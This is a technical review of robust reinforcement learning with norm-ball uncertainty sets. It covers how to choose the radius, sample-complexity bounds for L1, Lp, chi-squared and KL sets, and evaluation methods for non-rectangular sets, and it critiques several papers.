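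*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a radius to cover estimation error but tests robustness to added noise. Its uncertainty set is bounded by the average KL divergence from the estimated model, so it is not a norm ball, and the radius is large enough for the set to contain the true model with high probability. For 12 state-action pairs with four outcomes each, the formula gives a radius of about 0.17 at 100 samples per pair and 0.003 at 10,000. The benchmark tests add random noise to the transitions after training, with a standard deviation of 5% of each state change. Several existing methods that learn from fixed datasets do much worse under this noise. More clean data would shrink the radius but not the noise, so the theorem behind the radius doesn't explain the robustness that the tests measure.

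For a norm ball, the triangle inequality gives a simple way to cover both sources of error. If the estimated row is within $\beta_{\text{est}}$ of the row in the training environment, and deployment changes that row by at most $\beta_{\text{change}}$, the ball needs a radius of

$$\beta=\beta_{\text{est}}+\beta_{\text{change}} .$$

Suppose up to 5% of the transition probability may move after deployment, which gives $\beta_{\text{change}}=0.1$ in L1. In the example with four successors, the total radius is 0.50 with 100 samples per state-action pair and 0.14 with 10,000. More data can't reduce the radius below 0.1.

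Estimation error can also persist in a large dataset. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of an operator who always replaces a machine early. However long the log, it contains little information about how a worn machine behaves. The paper builds uncertainty sets over action values instead of transition models, but the same point applies to norm balls. The relevant $n$ is the number of observations for each state-action pair. With four or fewer, the L1 formula in the example gives a radius above 2, so the ball at that confidence level contains every possible transition distribution. A single radius based on the average count would understate the uncertainty for such a pair.

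### What happens when the radius varies

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) trained neural networks on the cart-pole task using total variation sets with radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which correspond to L1 radii of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. They trained the agents in the standard environment, then tested them with some actions replaced by random ones, a weaker force on the cart or a different pole length.

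| Change in the environment | Gain in return from raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 60% to 160% |
| Weaker force | 30% to 80% |
| Different pole length | 50% to 150% |

A radius of 0.4 usually gave results in between. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the gains level off at around 0.4 to 0.6 and recommend that range. The evidence for levelling off is thin, because 0.6 was the largest radius they tried and it still tended to do better than 0.4. The study therefore can't show where further caution starts to reduce returns.

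The cart-pole results suggest that robustness sacrificed little performance. Across pole lengths from a quarter of the standard to double, including the standard length, the robust agent's return stayed near the maximum of 500. The best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. Cart-pole may be a favourable case, because a controller that keeps the pole well centred does well in the standard environment and also has more room for error in the others.

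There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers when choosing a radius for another problem. Each result averages only three training runs. Ghosh and colleagues write that they chose the radius by performance in the standard environment, but they used 0.6 for random actions and 0.5 for the other two changes. That criterion alone would have given one radius for all three, so the test results probably influenced the choice. They also chose another setting separately for different kinds of change. Enlarging the network that estimates the adversary's effect raised returns by 40% to 250%, as much as changing the radius did.

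A more serious problem is that the paper's pseudocode doesn't match the worst-case update in its theory. The pseudocode, which the paper says follows the implementation, adds the adversary's term to the ordinary next-state value and trains the network that computes that term to bring it close to zero. The resulting target can be almost the same as in non-robust learning. If the experiments used this update, the gains may have little to do with the size of the ball.

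In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément measured more directly how much reward robust policies lose when the nominal model is correct. They scaled the rewards so that the best nominal policy earned 100 under that model. Their uncertainty sets limit the total deviation with a budget and are not plain norm balls. Across three settings, policies from s-rectangular sets earned 91.5, 91.4 and 89.6 under the nominal model. Policies from sets in which a few common factors determine all the rows earned 100 in one setting and 92.9 in the other two.

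The identical scores suggest that the same policy was optimal in both settings. We would expect this if robustness lowers the score in jumps, as it does in the choice between the bold and the safe action. A small increase in the radius may then leave the score unchanged or lower it by several per cent, and testing only two or three radii can easily miss where the jump is.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the robust method performed best under noise and roughly matched the leading methods without it. Here too, caution did not clearly reduce performance without noise, though the uncertainty set was again based on KL divergence.

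### Three ways to choose

The first option is to fix a confidence level and compute the radius from the data. This is the only one of the three options with a guarantee, and it automatically gives larger balls to rarely tried actions. It assumes that the transitions are independent draws from the environment in which the agent will act. The Bayesian version also needs a sensible prior, because a wrong one can make the ball too small, and the posterior samples alone aren't enough to detect this.

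If the main concern is a change in the environment, one can train with several radii and compare the policies in held-out environments that differ from the training one in plausible ways, such as other sites, seasons or simulator settings. This directly measures how well each policy handles such changes, even if the norm describes them poorly. But it assumes that the held-out environments resemble the future ones. A fair estimate of the final return also needs a further set of environments that weren't used to choose the radius.

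Measuring the distance between environments directly avoids the training runs, but sampling noise inflates the estimate. Two independent samples of 100 transitions from the same row of transition probabilities, $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$, differ by about 0.19 on average in the L1 norm, so one has to allow for this noise before calling a difference a shift.

In a third approach, the user decides how much nominal return to give up, say 5%, and takes the largest radius whose policy stays within that limit. In Goyal and Grand-Clément's problem, a limit of 5% would rule out all three s-rectangular policies, while a limit of 10% would admit two of them. The rule is easy to explain to whoever bears the loss. It needs no estimate of how large a change might be, so it also doesn't show how much protection the user gets for the lost return. It assumes that the nominal model is accurate enough to measure that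 loss.

Loss in this rule has to mean the nominal return lost by using the robust policy, not the gap between the nominal and guaranteed returns. If the radius is the same everywhere and the penalty form is exact, changing the radius does not change the policy, so no nominal return is lost, but the gap still grows in proportion to the radius. Limiting the gap would therefore reject some radii that do not reduce the nominal return, whereas a limit on lost nominal return would accept every radius for which the penalty form is exact.

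## How many samples does robust learning need?

The learner usually has to estimate the centre of the ball from data. The standard setting for studying how many samples this takes is a simulator, also called a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state-action pair on request. Here $P_0$ stands for the simulator's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The learner draws $N$ next states for each pair, $NSA$ samples in total, and uses the observed frequencies to estimate $P_0$. It then solves the robust problem for a ball of fixed radius $\beta$ around the estimate.

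The learner succeeds if, in every state, its policy's robust value for the ball around the true $P_0$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible robust value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma=0.99$ no value exceeds 100.

An upper bound is a number of samples with which some method succeeds with high probability on every problem of a given size. A lower bound is a number below which every method fails on some problem with a fixed probability, 1/8 in the results that follow. To prove one, researchers build two problems with different best policies whose nominal models are so similar that the samples can't reliably tell them apart. Both kinds of bound usually leave out constant factors and logarithms. For ordinary, non-robust learning they meet at

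$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

which is a million samples per pair at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

### From S² to S

The first upper bounds for robust learning were much higher. In 2022, Panaganti and Kalathil proved a bound of $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for total variation. Another bound from that year, by Yang, Zhang and Zhang, had $\beta^2$ in the denominator, so it grew without limit as the ball shrank to a point, even though the problem then becomes ordinary learning.

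The extra factor of $S$ comes from the same difficulty as in choosing a radius. A bound for a fixed value vector doesn't cover the vector that the planner computes from the data. A bound that holds for all possible vectors at once does cover it, but adds about a factor of $S$.

Later proofs use a construction that Agarwal and coauthors introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2020. To analyse the samples from one state, the construction replaces that state with one that always returns to itself and gives a fixed reward $u$. The values in the altered model don't depend on the original state's samples, so a bound for a fixed vector applies. For the right $u$, the altered model has the same values as the original, and checking a fine grid of possible $u$ adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

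Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used this construction for Lp balls and removed the extra $S$. Their bound matched the ordinary rate only for radii below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, about 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, then settled the total variation case for nearly all radii. They proved upper and lower bounds of

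$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\;\beta\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

They measure $\beta$ in total variation, which is half the L1 radius, but this changes the result only by a constant. With 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas give:

| Result | Total samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^9$ |
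| Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022 | $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Clavier and colleagues, 2023 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Shi and colleagues, 2023 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\beta\}\varepsilon^2)$ | $2\times10^7$ |

The upper bound of Shi and colleagues holds for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{\max\{1-\gamma,\beta\}}$, which is 1.4 in the example. Their lower bound holds only for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.05.

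The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but the lower bound has a constant of about 0.00001, while a later proof of the upper bound, by Clavier and colleagues in 2024, has one of about 2.3 million. The formulas are useful for comparing problems, but not for deciding how many samples to collect.

### Why can a larger ball need fewer samples?

In the example, robust learning needs 50 times fewer samples than ordinary learning, and a larger radius would reduce the number further. This happens because the adversary brings the states' values closer together, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities matter less.

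Suppose the adversary can always move a probability $\mu$ to the worst state. Let $M$ be the highest robust value and $L$ the lowest. From the best state, the agent collects at most 1 and then lands in a state worth at most $M$, except that with probability $\mu$ it lands in the worst one:

$$M\le 1+\gamma\big[(1-\mu)M+\mu L\big].$$

Since $L$ is not negative, it follows that

$$M-L\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\mu}.$$

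At $\gamma=0.99$, the range can be as large as 100 without an adversary, but only about 2 with $\mu=0.5$, because a good position can't stay valuable for long if the agent has an even chance of losing it at every step.

It remains to connect the range to the number of samples. One might expect the number to grow with the square of the range, because the variance of the next state's value can be that large. But a state's value differs from the discounted expected value of the next state by only one reward, so the values can't swing across the whole range at every step. Over a long run, the average variance per step is at most of the order of the range itself. With $N$ samples per pair, the error in a policy's value is therefore about $\sqrt{\text{range}/N}\,/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

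$$N\approx\frac{\text{range}}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A range of $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the ordinary rate, and a range of $1/\beta$ gives the robust one.

Ordinary learning can benefit from the same effect. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, list its rate as $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ for problems with mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. A total variation adversary effectively makes every problem mix in about $1/\beta$ steps. The factor of 50 is therefore relative to the hardest ordinary problems, which mix slowly. If every action already leads to one particular state with probability at least $\beta$, ordinary learning has the lower rate too, so robust learning needs no fewer samples.

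### A different target

The two learners also have different objectives. With an L1 ball of radius 2, for example, the best robust policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so a learner that knows the rewards can find it without any samples.

Being within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum does not guarantee that a policy is close to optimal for the true model. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.99 and keeps the agent where it is, while another gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where every reward is zero. At $\gamma=0.99$ under the true model, staying has a value of 99 and leaving has a value of 1. The robust policy leaves. Its robust error is zero, but its value under the true model is 98 below the optimum.

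The comparison also depends on how we measure accuracy. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100, but half of a range of 2. If both learners have to be accurate to 1% of their own range, the robust learner needs $\varepsilon=0.02$ and therefore 50 million samples per pair, 50 times as many as the ordinary learner. A fixed $\varepsilon$ is still the natural choice when the error represents, say, an amount of money. Two policies can also differ by much more than the range if one earns more in every state.

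Finally, robust learning needs fewer samples only if the radius stays fixed. A radius fitted to the same data shrinks as samples accumulate and eventually falls below $1-\gamma$, where the robust and ordinary rates are the same.

### Norms other than L1

In their 2024 paper, Clavier and colleagues extended the rate to general Lp norms. For sa-rectangular balls, their upper and lower bounds are both

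$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\;C_g\beta\}\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_g=\frac{1}{\min_s\|e_s\|},$$

where $e_s$ is the vector with a 1 for state $s$ and zeros elsewhere. The constant $C_g$ is 1 for every unweighted Lp norm, so these norms all have the same rate. Moving a probability $\mu$ to the worst state changes a row by at most $2^{1/p}\mu$ in the Lp norm. The adversary can therefore always move at least $\beta/2$ with an L1 ball, $0.71\beta$ with an L2 ball and $\beta$ with an L∞ ball, unless the row has less than that left to move. The difference between the norms is at most a factor of two.

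For weighted norms, this $C_g$ is too favourable. It uses the state with the smallest $\|e_s\|$, but the adversary has to move probability to the worst state, which may have a much larger weight. Suppose there are two states with rewards 1 and 0, each with a single action that keeps the agent where it is. If their L1 weights are 1 and 100 respectively and the radius is 0.5, the adversary can move only about 0.005 of probability to the bad state. At $\gamma=0.99$ the values then differ by 67, while the paper's bound on the range is 2. A safe constant would use the largest $\|e_s\|$. The weights that Russel and colleagues recommend are large for the worst states, so much of the saving in samples may disappear in practice.

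The upper bound also requires the norm to be smooth, with continuous second derivatives. The proof covers finite $p\ge2$, and a separate argument covers L1. Neither covers L∞ balls or norms with $p$ between 1 and 2.

Smoothness matters because of the truncated values in the exact update. For L1, the truncation caps all values at a single level. For L2, the cap on a successor's value depends on its nominal probability, so an error in the estimated row also shifts the caps. The smoothness constant $C_S$ limits how far they can shift. (The 2023 paper used a single cap for every norm. In the earlier example with nominal row $(0,0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and an L2 radius of 0.1, the best single cap gives a worst-case value of 5.74, but the correct one is 5.83. Its bounds for norms other than L1 therefore rest on a formula that isn't exact.)

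The shifting caps add a further term to the upper bound,

$$\frac{SA\,C_S\,\|\mathbf 1\|_q}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon},\qquad C_S\|\mathbf 1\|_q\le(p-1)\,S^{2/q}.$$

For L2, the product $C_S\|\mathbf 1\|_q$ is at most $S$. The upper bound on this product grows with $p$, which is why the proof can't cover L∞.

Clavier and colleagues consider the extra term mild because it grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, so the main term dominates once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But with an L2 ball, 100 states and $\beta=0.5$, the stated condition is $\varepsilon\le0.005$, on a scale where values can reach 100. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the extra term alone is a million samples per pair, as many as ordinary learning needs, so the upper bound no longer guarantees a saving. The lower bound has no such term, so the extra term may be an artefact of the proof. For now, the case that robustness saves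 samples is much stronger for L1 than for L2.

### Shared balls

When the actions in a state share a ball, the policy affects the number of samples. In terms of the shared radius $\beta_s$, the same for every state, the 2024 upper bound for an unweighted smooth norm is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\big\{1-\gamma,\;\beta_s\min_s\|\pi_s\|_q\big\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It also holds for L1, without the smoothness term. The minimum covers every state and both the learned policy and the best robust policy.

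As with the penalty, the policy norm determines how much the adversary can do with a shared budget, so a more random policy leaves the values less compressed. For L1 with 10 actions, $\beta_s=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the saving over ordinary learning is a factor of 50 if the policies are deterministic everywhere. The guaranteed saving drops to a factor of 5 if either policy chooses uniformly among all 10 actions in even one state.

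Clavier and colleagues compare shared and separate balls after rescaling the shared radius to $A^{1/p}\beta$. The term with the policy norm is then always at least $\beta$, so the bound for shared balls is never worse than the bound for separate balls. It improves on the bound of Yang and coauthors, which grew with $S^2A^2$ for shared balls.

The formula overstates the reduction in samples for large shared budgets. With 10 actions and $\beta=0.5$, the rescaled L1 radius is 5, so by the formula a deterministic policy would need 500 times fewer samples than ordinary learning. But once the adversary has moved all of an action's probability, it can't compress the values any further, and they can still differ by one reward. The range argument therefore supports only about 100 times fewer samples.

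The paper also gives the first lower bound for s-rectangular sets, $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\beta_s\}\varepsilon^2)$, for the L∞ norm. Clavier and colleagues take it as evidence that their upper bound is tight, but their proof of the upper bound doesn't cover L∞. A shared L∞ ball is also the same set as separate L∞ balls for each action, so the lower bound gives little information about the L1 and L2 cases, where perturbing one action leaves less of the budget for the others.

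### Chi-squared and KL sets can cost more

This saving doesn't hold for every kind of uncertainty set. Shi and colleagues found that with chi-squared sets of radius about 1, every method needs at least $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples on some problems. At $\gamma=0.99$, that is 100 times the ordinary rate.

A row with two successors helps explain the difference. If the bad successor has nominal probability $x$, a chi-squared adversary with radius $\rho$ can raise it to $x+\sqrt{\rho\,x(1-x)}$. With $\rho=1$, a nominal probability of 0.001 becomes 0.033, and one of 0.002 becomes 0.047. An estimation error of 0.001 therefore grows to 0.014, so the learner has to estimate rare events very accurately. An L1 adversary adds the same amount to either nominal probability, so the error stays at 0.001.

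KL sets have a similar weakness. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, proved new bounds that depend on $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. For very small radii, robust learning costs the same as ordinary learning. For radii from $1-\gamma$ up to $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the lower bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by

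$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\beta e^{\beta}}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\beta^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL radius of 0.5, this factor is at least 82. Learning with a total variation ball of radius 0.5 needs 50 times fewer samples than ordinary learning, although the same radius allows different amounts of change under the two measures.

Once the KL radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. A transition with probability $p_{\min}$ takes about $1/p_{\min}$ samples to observe, so the learner needs about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples in total, regardless of $\varepsilon$.

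*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si) proves an upper bound of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for s-rectangular sets based on divergences. None of these chi-squared, KL or s-rectangular divergence results gives a rate for norm balls. The 2025 survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still lists tight bounds for broad families of sets as an open question.

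### Without a discount factor or a simulator

When the objective is the long-run average reward, there is no discount factor, and the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Chen, Wang and Si prove a rate of $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $SA\,t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary learning. Their result covers KL and related divergences, and it requires a radius small enough that every model in the set still mixes.

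Two other papers include total variation, so their results apply to L1 balls. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the value of a fixed policy, and *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers learning a better policy. In both, the number of samples grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Neither rate shows the reduction in samples that larger balls bring in discounted problems.

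A fixed dataset is harder to learn from than a simulator because the learner can't choose which state-action pairs to sample. For total variation balls, Shi and colleagues show that their upper bound on the number of samples still holds if $1/\mu_{\min}$ replaces $SA$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. With 1,000 pairs, the bound is unchanged if all pairs are sampled equally often, but it is ten times larger if the rarest pair supplies only 0.01% of the data.

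Learning by acting in the nominal environment can be harder still. An L1 adversary may send the agent to a state that the agent almost never reaches in that environment. The robust value depends on how well the agent would act there, but the agent has no data about the state and, without a simulator, can't request any. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed can then be exponentially large. They avoid this by assuming that the adversary uses only transitions that the nominal model allows. An L1 ball needs an extra restriction to meet this condition, such as including only distributions over the nominal successors.

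## What if one ball covers the whole model?

Rectangular sets keep the Bellman update because the adversary chooses separately in each state. But this also allows every state to be as bad as possible at once, which is very unlikely if the errors in the model are independent of each other.

### Every state at its worst

In the earlier two-state example, with rewards of 1 and 0, even nominal rows and $\gamma=0.9$, suppose each row has its own L2 ball of radius 0.14. The adversary can then move 0.1 of probability from the first state to the second in both rows. The combined change has an L2 norm of 0.2, so a single L2 ball of radius 0.14 around the whole model excludes it. Within that ball, the adversary can move 0.1 in one row or about 0.07 in each. For an agent that starts in the first state, using the single ball reduces the worst-case loss in expected discounted return from 0.9 to 0.64.

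If we plot the probability moved in one row against the probability moved in the other, the separate balls form a square and the single ball is the disc inside it. With ten rows, the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. Kumar and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the dual formulation, prove that this share shrinks exponentially as the model grows, and they conclude that rectangular sets are overly conservative. But volume exaggerates how conservative they are, because the loss depends on how far a set extends in the harmful direction, and a corner of the ten-dimensional cube is only 3.2 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

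As with actions that share a ball, a single ball fitted to data needs a larger radius than separate ones. With 100 state-action pairs, again with five equally likely successors and 1,000 observed transitions each, a single L2 ball needs a radius of about 0.30 for 95% confidence, while separate balls need about 0.063 each. Compared with separate balls, the single ball roughly halves the loss if the agent visits all the pairs equally often, but makes it almost five times as large if the agent spends nearly all its time on one pair. The losses are equal when the agent divides its time evenly among about 23 pairs.

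For pure sampling error, statistical theory still favours a joint set. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that statistically optimal sets are often not rectangular, and gives the example of ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate for large samples. When the rows come from independent samples, such an ellipsoid is a single weighted L2 ball.

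Separate balls protect better than a single ball of the same radius against errors with a common cause. For example, if a simulator underestimates how slippery the floor is, every row is wrong in the same direction. A single ball excludes the corner models that result.

### One budget for the whole table

The non-rectangular Lp set has one norm budget for the entire transition table:

$$\mathcal{U}_p=\Big\{P\;:\;\|P-P_0\|_p\le\beta,\;\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)=1\text{ for all }(s,a)\Big\}.$$

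The norm covers all entries of all rows, and Kumar and colleagues again assume a radius small enough that every $P$ in the set is valid. For $p=\infty$, the set is again the same as with separate balls of radius $\beta$, so only finite $p$ gives a different set.

An L1 ball of radius 0.2 around the two-state model shows what goes wrong with the Bellman update. The adversary can move 0.1 of probability in total, and its best choice is to spend all of it on one row:

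| Start | Nominal value | Separate balls | Single ball | Row the adversary changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.05 | First |
| Second state | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.96 | Second |

The worst model depends on where the agent starts, so no single model attains the worst-case values for both starting states. The robust Bellman update gives each state the full budget, so it converges to 4.6 and 3.6, which are lower than the true worst-case values for this set.

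### Which sets decompose?

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the state-by-state calculation to be right for all rewards, policies and discount factors. For every choice of one linear objective per state, over that state's rows, a single model in the set must minimise all the objectives at once. Among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular sets meet this condition, and only sa-rectangular sets meet the corresponding condition for state-action pairs.

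The proof picks an extreme point of the admissible rows in each state. Almost every such point is the only minimiser of some objective. The model that minimises all these objectives must therefore combine exactly the chosen rows, so the set contains every combination of extreme rows. Because the set is convex, it also contains every other combination of admissible rows. Without convexity, the result has trivial exceptions, such as the four corners of a square plus its centre, since the centre is never the only minimiser.

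Ho and colleagues call the two rectangular forms "essentially the only" structures that decompose without restrictions on the rewards. The theorem allows rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, some other sets also decompose, but a single L1 or L2 ball still does not, as the two-state example shows.

Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee that one policy is best from every starting state, whatever the rewards. With a single ball, one therefore has to specify where the agent starts. For non-rectangular sets in general, the best policy may also need memory, but Kumar and colleagues consider only stationary policies.

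### Factor models

The factor models of Goyal and Grand-Clément are the best-known sets that decompose under the restriction on rewards. Each row is a mixture of a few factors,

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,w_i ,$$

where the weights $u_{sa}$ are known and each distribution $w_i$ may vary within its own set. In a hospital model, for example, one factor could describe how patients fare after a complication, and each treatment could lead to that factor with a known probability. An error in the factor then affects every treatment at once.

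This link doesn't restrict the adversary. The expected next-state value of a row is $\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\langle w_i,v\rangle$, so the worst $w_i$ is the one with the lowest $\langle w_i,v\rangle$, whichever row uses it. One choice of factors therefore makes every row as bad as possible. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each stationary policy has the same worst case under the factor set as under the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the factor set. The usual updates still work, and the optimal policy can be deterministic.

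In Goyal and Grand-Clément's experiments, the factor sets reduced nominal return less than the s-rectangular sets did. By this equivalence, the gain came from which rows the sets allowed, not from the links between rows.

If rewards depend on the next state, the links do matter. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, using a proof that OpenAI's ChatGPT found. The unknown distribution determines both the state the agent is in and the state it moves to, so the expected reward contains products of unknown probabilities.

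### The worst case in terms of visits

A single norm ball does restrict the adversary, so its worst case needs a different calculation. Kumar and colleagues first divide the budget $\beta$, as with a shared ball, but among all state-action pairs, with radii $b_{sa}$ that satisfy $\sum_{s,a}b_{sa}^p\le\beta^p$. Each division gives an ordinary sa-rectangular set, and $\mathcal{U}_p$ is the union of these sets.

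Within each of them, the worst model is the familiar rank-one change $P_0-bk^\top$, where $k$ is a direction with $\|k\|_p\le1$ and entries that sum to zero. The worst model in the union is also the worst in one of its members, so it has the same form. It remains to choose $b$ and $k$. The Sherman–Morrison formula expresses the policy's worst-case return using only quantities from the nominal model:

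$$J_{\text{robust}}=J-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle d,b^\pi\rangle\,\langle k,v\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,D_0b^\pi\rangle},\qquad b^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,b_{sa}.$$

Here $J$ is the nominal return from the chosen starting distribution, $v$ contains the nominal values, $D_0$ is the matrix of expected discounted visits, and $d$ contains the visits from the starting distribution. Kumar and colleagues call this a dual formulation because it describes a policy by its visits, as the dual linear programme of an ordinary MDP does.

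In the numerator, $\langle d,b^\pi\rangle$ is large if the adversary concentrates its change on states the agent visits often, and $\langle k,v\rangle$ is large if $k$ steers the agent from valuable states to poor ones. The denominator accounts for how the change affects later visits. In the two-state example, altering the first row makes the agent return to that row's state less often, so the denominator is 1.09 and the damage shrinks. Altering the second row makes the agent return to that row's state more often, so the denominator is 0.91 and the damage grows.

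For an L1 ball, this formula makes evaluation easy. With $k$ fixed, the fraction is a ratio of two linear functions of $b$, so its maximum lies at a corner, where one row gets the whole budget. By the same argument, the best $k$ moves probability from one successor to another. Only the most likely action in each state needs checking. With 100 states, that leaves about a million combinations, each taking a few operations once $D_0$ is known. The later conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), accordingly claims a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for L1.

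### Bisection for the L2 ball

For other norms, Kumar and colleagues search for the loss by bisection. To test a trial loss $\lambda$, they multiply out the fraction and ask whether the adversary can reach it:

$$F(\lambda)=\max_b\;\kappa_q\big(\gamma\,(v\,d^\top-\lambda D_0)\,b^\pi\big)\;\ge\;\lambda .$$

If so, the true loss is at least $\lambda$, and otherwise it is smaller. The lemma in the main text reverses this comparison, but the algorithm uses the correct direction. The dispersion $\kappa_q$ appears because the best $k$ for a given $b$ solves the same problem as the adversary's deviation in a single row. The paper always subtracts the mean, which is correct only for L2. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 10, and 14 halvings determine it to within 0.001.

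Each test still requires a maximisation over $b$. For L2, the quantity to maximise is the length of a matrix times $b$, with $\|b\|_2\le\beta$ and no negative entries. Without the sign condition, the maximum would be $\beta$ times the matrix's largest singular value. To enforce the condition, the paper's spectral method computes the eigenvectors corresponding to the singular values, sets their negative entries to zero, rescales them and keeps the most promising one. The result is only guaranteed to reach 71% of the maximum, and an underestimate makes the policy look safer than it is.

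The sign condition is unnecessary. A negative $b_{sa}$ shifts that row in the opposite direction, but the resulting model is still in the ball, so its loss can't exceed the worst case. We can therefore use the largest singular value, and the bisection then finds the exact loss to any chosen precision in polynomial time if every model in the ball is valid.

In the experiments, Kumar and colleagues evaluated fixed policies on random models with eight actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and L2 balls, mostly of radius 0.01. Given equal time, the bisection found much more damaging models than random sampling did. A general-purpose local optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. A separate test of the spectral step used random matrices:

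| Matrix size | Spectral method | General-purpose optimiser | Time, spectral | Time, optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.45 | 4.46 | 0.0007 s | 0.005 s |
| 100 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 0.001 s | 0.28 s |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 54.3 | 0.17 s | 314 s |

The spectral method is much faster and falls about 5% short on the larger matrices, far less than its guarantee allows. These tests measure how well the algorithm finds the worst case. They don't compare policies trained with single and separate balls, so they provide no evidence that the single ball gives better policies.

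### What remains hard

Kumar and colleagues argue that the general NP-hardness result doesn't apply to norm balls, because its proof needs many linear constraints that link the states, while a norm ball has only one budget. This doesn't show that the problem is easy. For finite $p$ other than 1 and 2, each bisection step still maximises a convex function, which can have many local maxima.

The validity assumption is also harder to satisfy than before, since the adversary can use the whole radius on one row. In the example with 100 pairs, the fitted radius of 0.30 allows negative probabilities, because the limit for five equally likely successors is 0.22. As in the rectangular case, the rank-one formula fails on a grid, where the rows don't share one direction $k$.

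Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. In a plot of ten million random policies for a model with three states and two actions, the set of visit matrices that policies can produce appears to be non-convex. Kumar and colleagues therefore use policy gradients and recompute the worst model at every step. Their bound on the total number of iterations grows like $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. The 2023 policy gradient paper gives a scheme with a global optimality guarantee for general non-rectangular sets, but no method for these sets can be fast on every problem unless P = NP.

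### Limiting how often things go wrong

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) link the states differently, using $k$-rectangular uncertainty sets. This means that whatever the adversary has chosen in some states, at most $k$ different sets of options can remain for the others. A planner can then add the current set of options to the state and use dynamic programming on the enlarged problem.

The related "lightning does not strike twice" model limits the number of deviations from the nominal model. Suppose the adversary in the two-state example may move 0.1 of probability on at most three steps. It does the most damage by acting on the first three, and the loss is $0.09\,(1+0.9+0.81)=0.24$, compared with 0.9 if it can act on every step. The planner has to track how many deviations remain, so a problem with 100 states grows to 400.

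This can make the agent much less cautious when failures, such as breakdowns, are rare, and it keeps the computation manageable. But the policy now depends on the number of past deviations, which the agent has to observe. Grand-Clément questions how it could, because a single next state rarely reveals which distribution produced it. The agent could observe a breakdown that triggers an alarm, but not a small shift in probabilities. The 2016 results also rely on a finite horizon.
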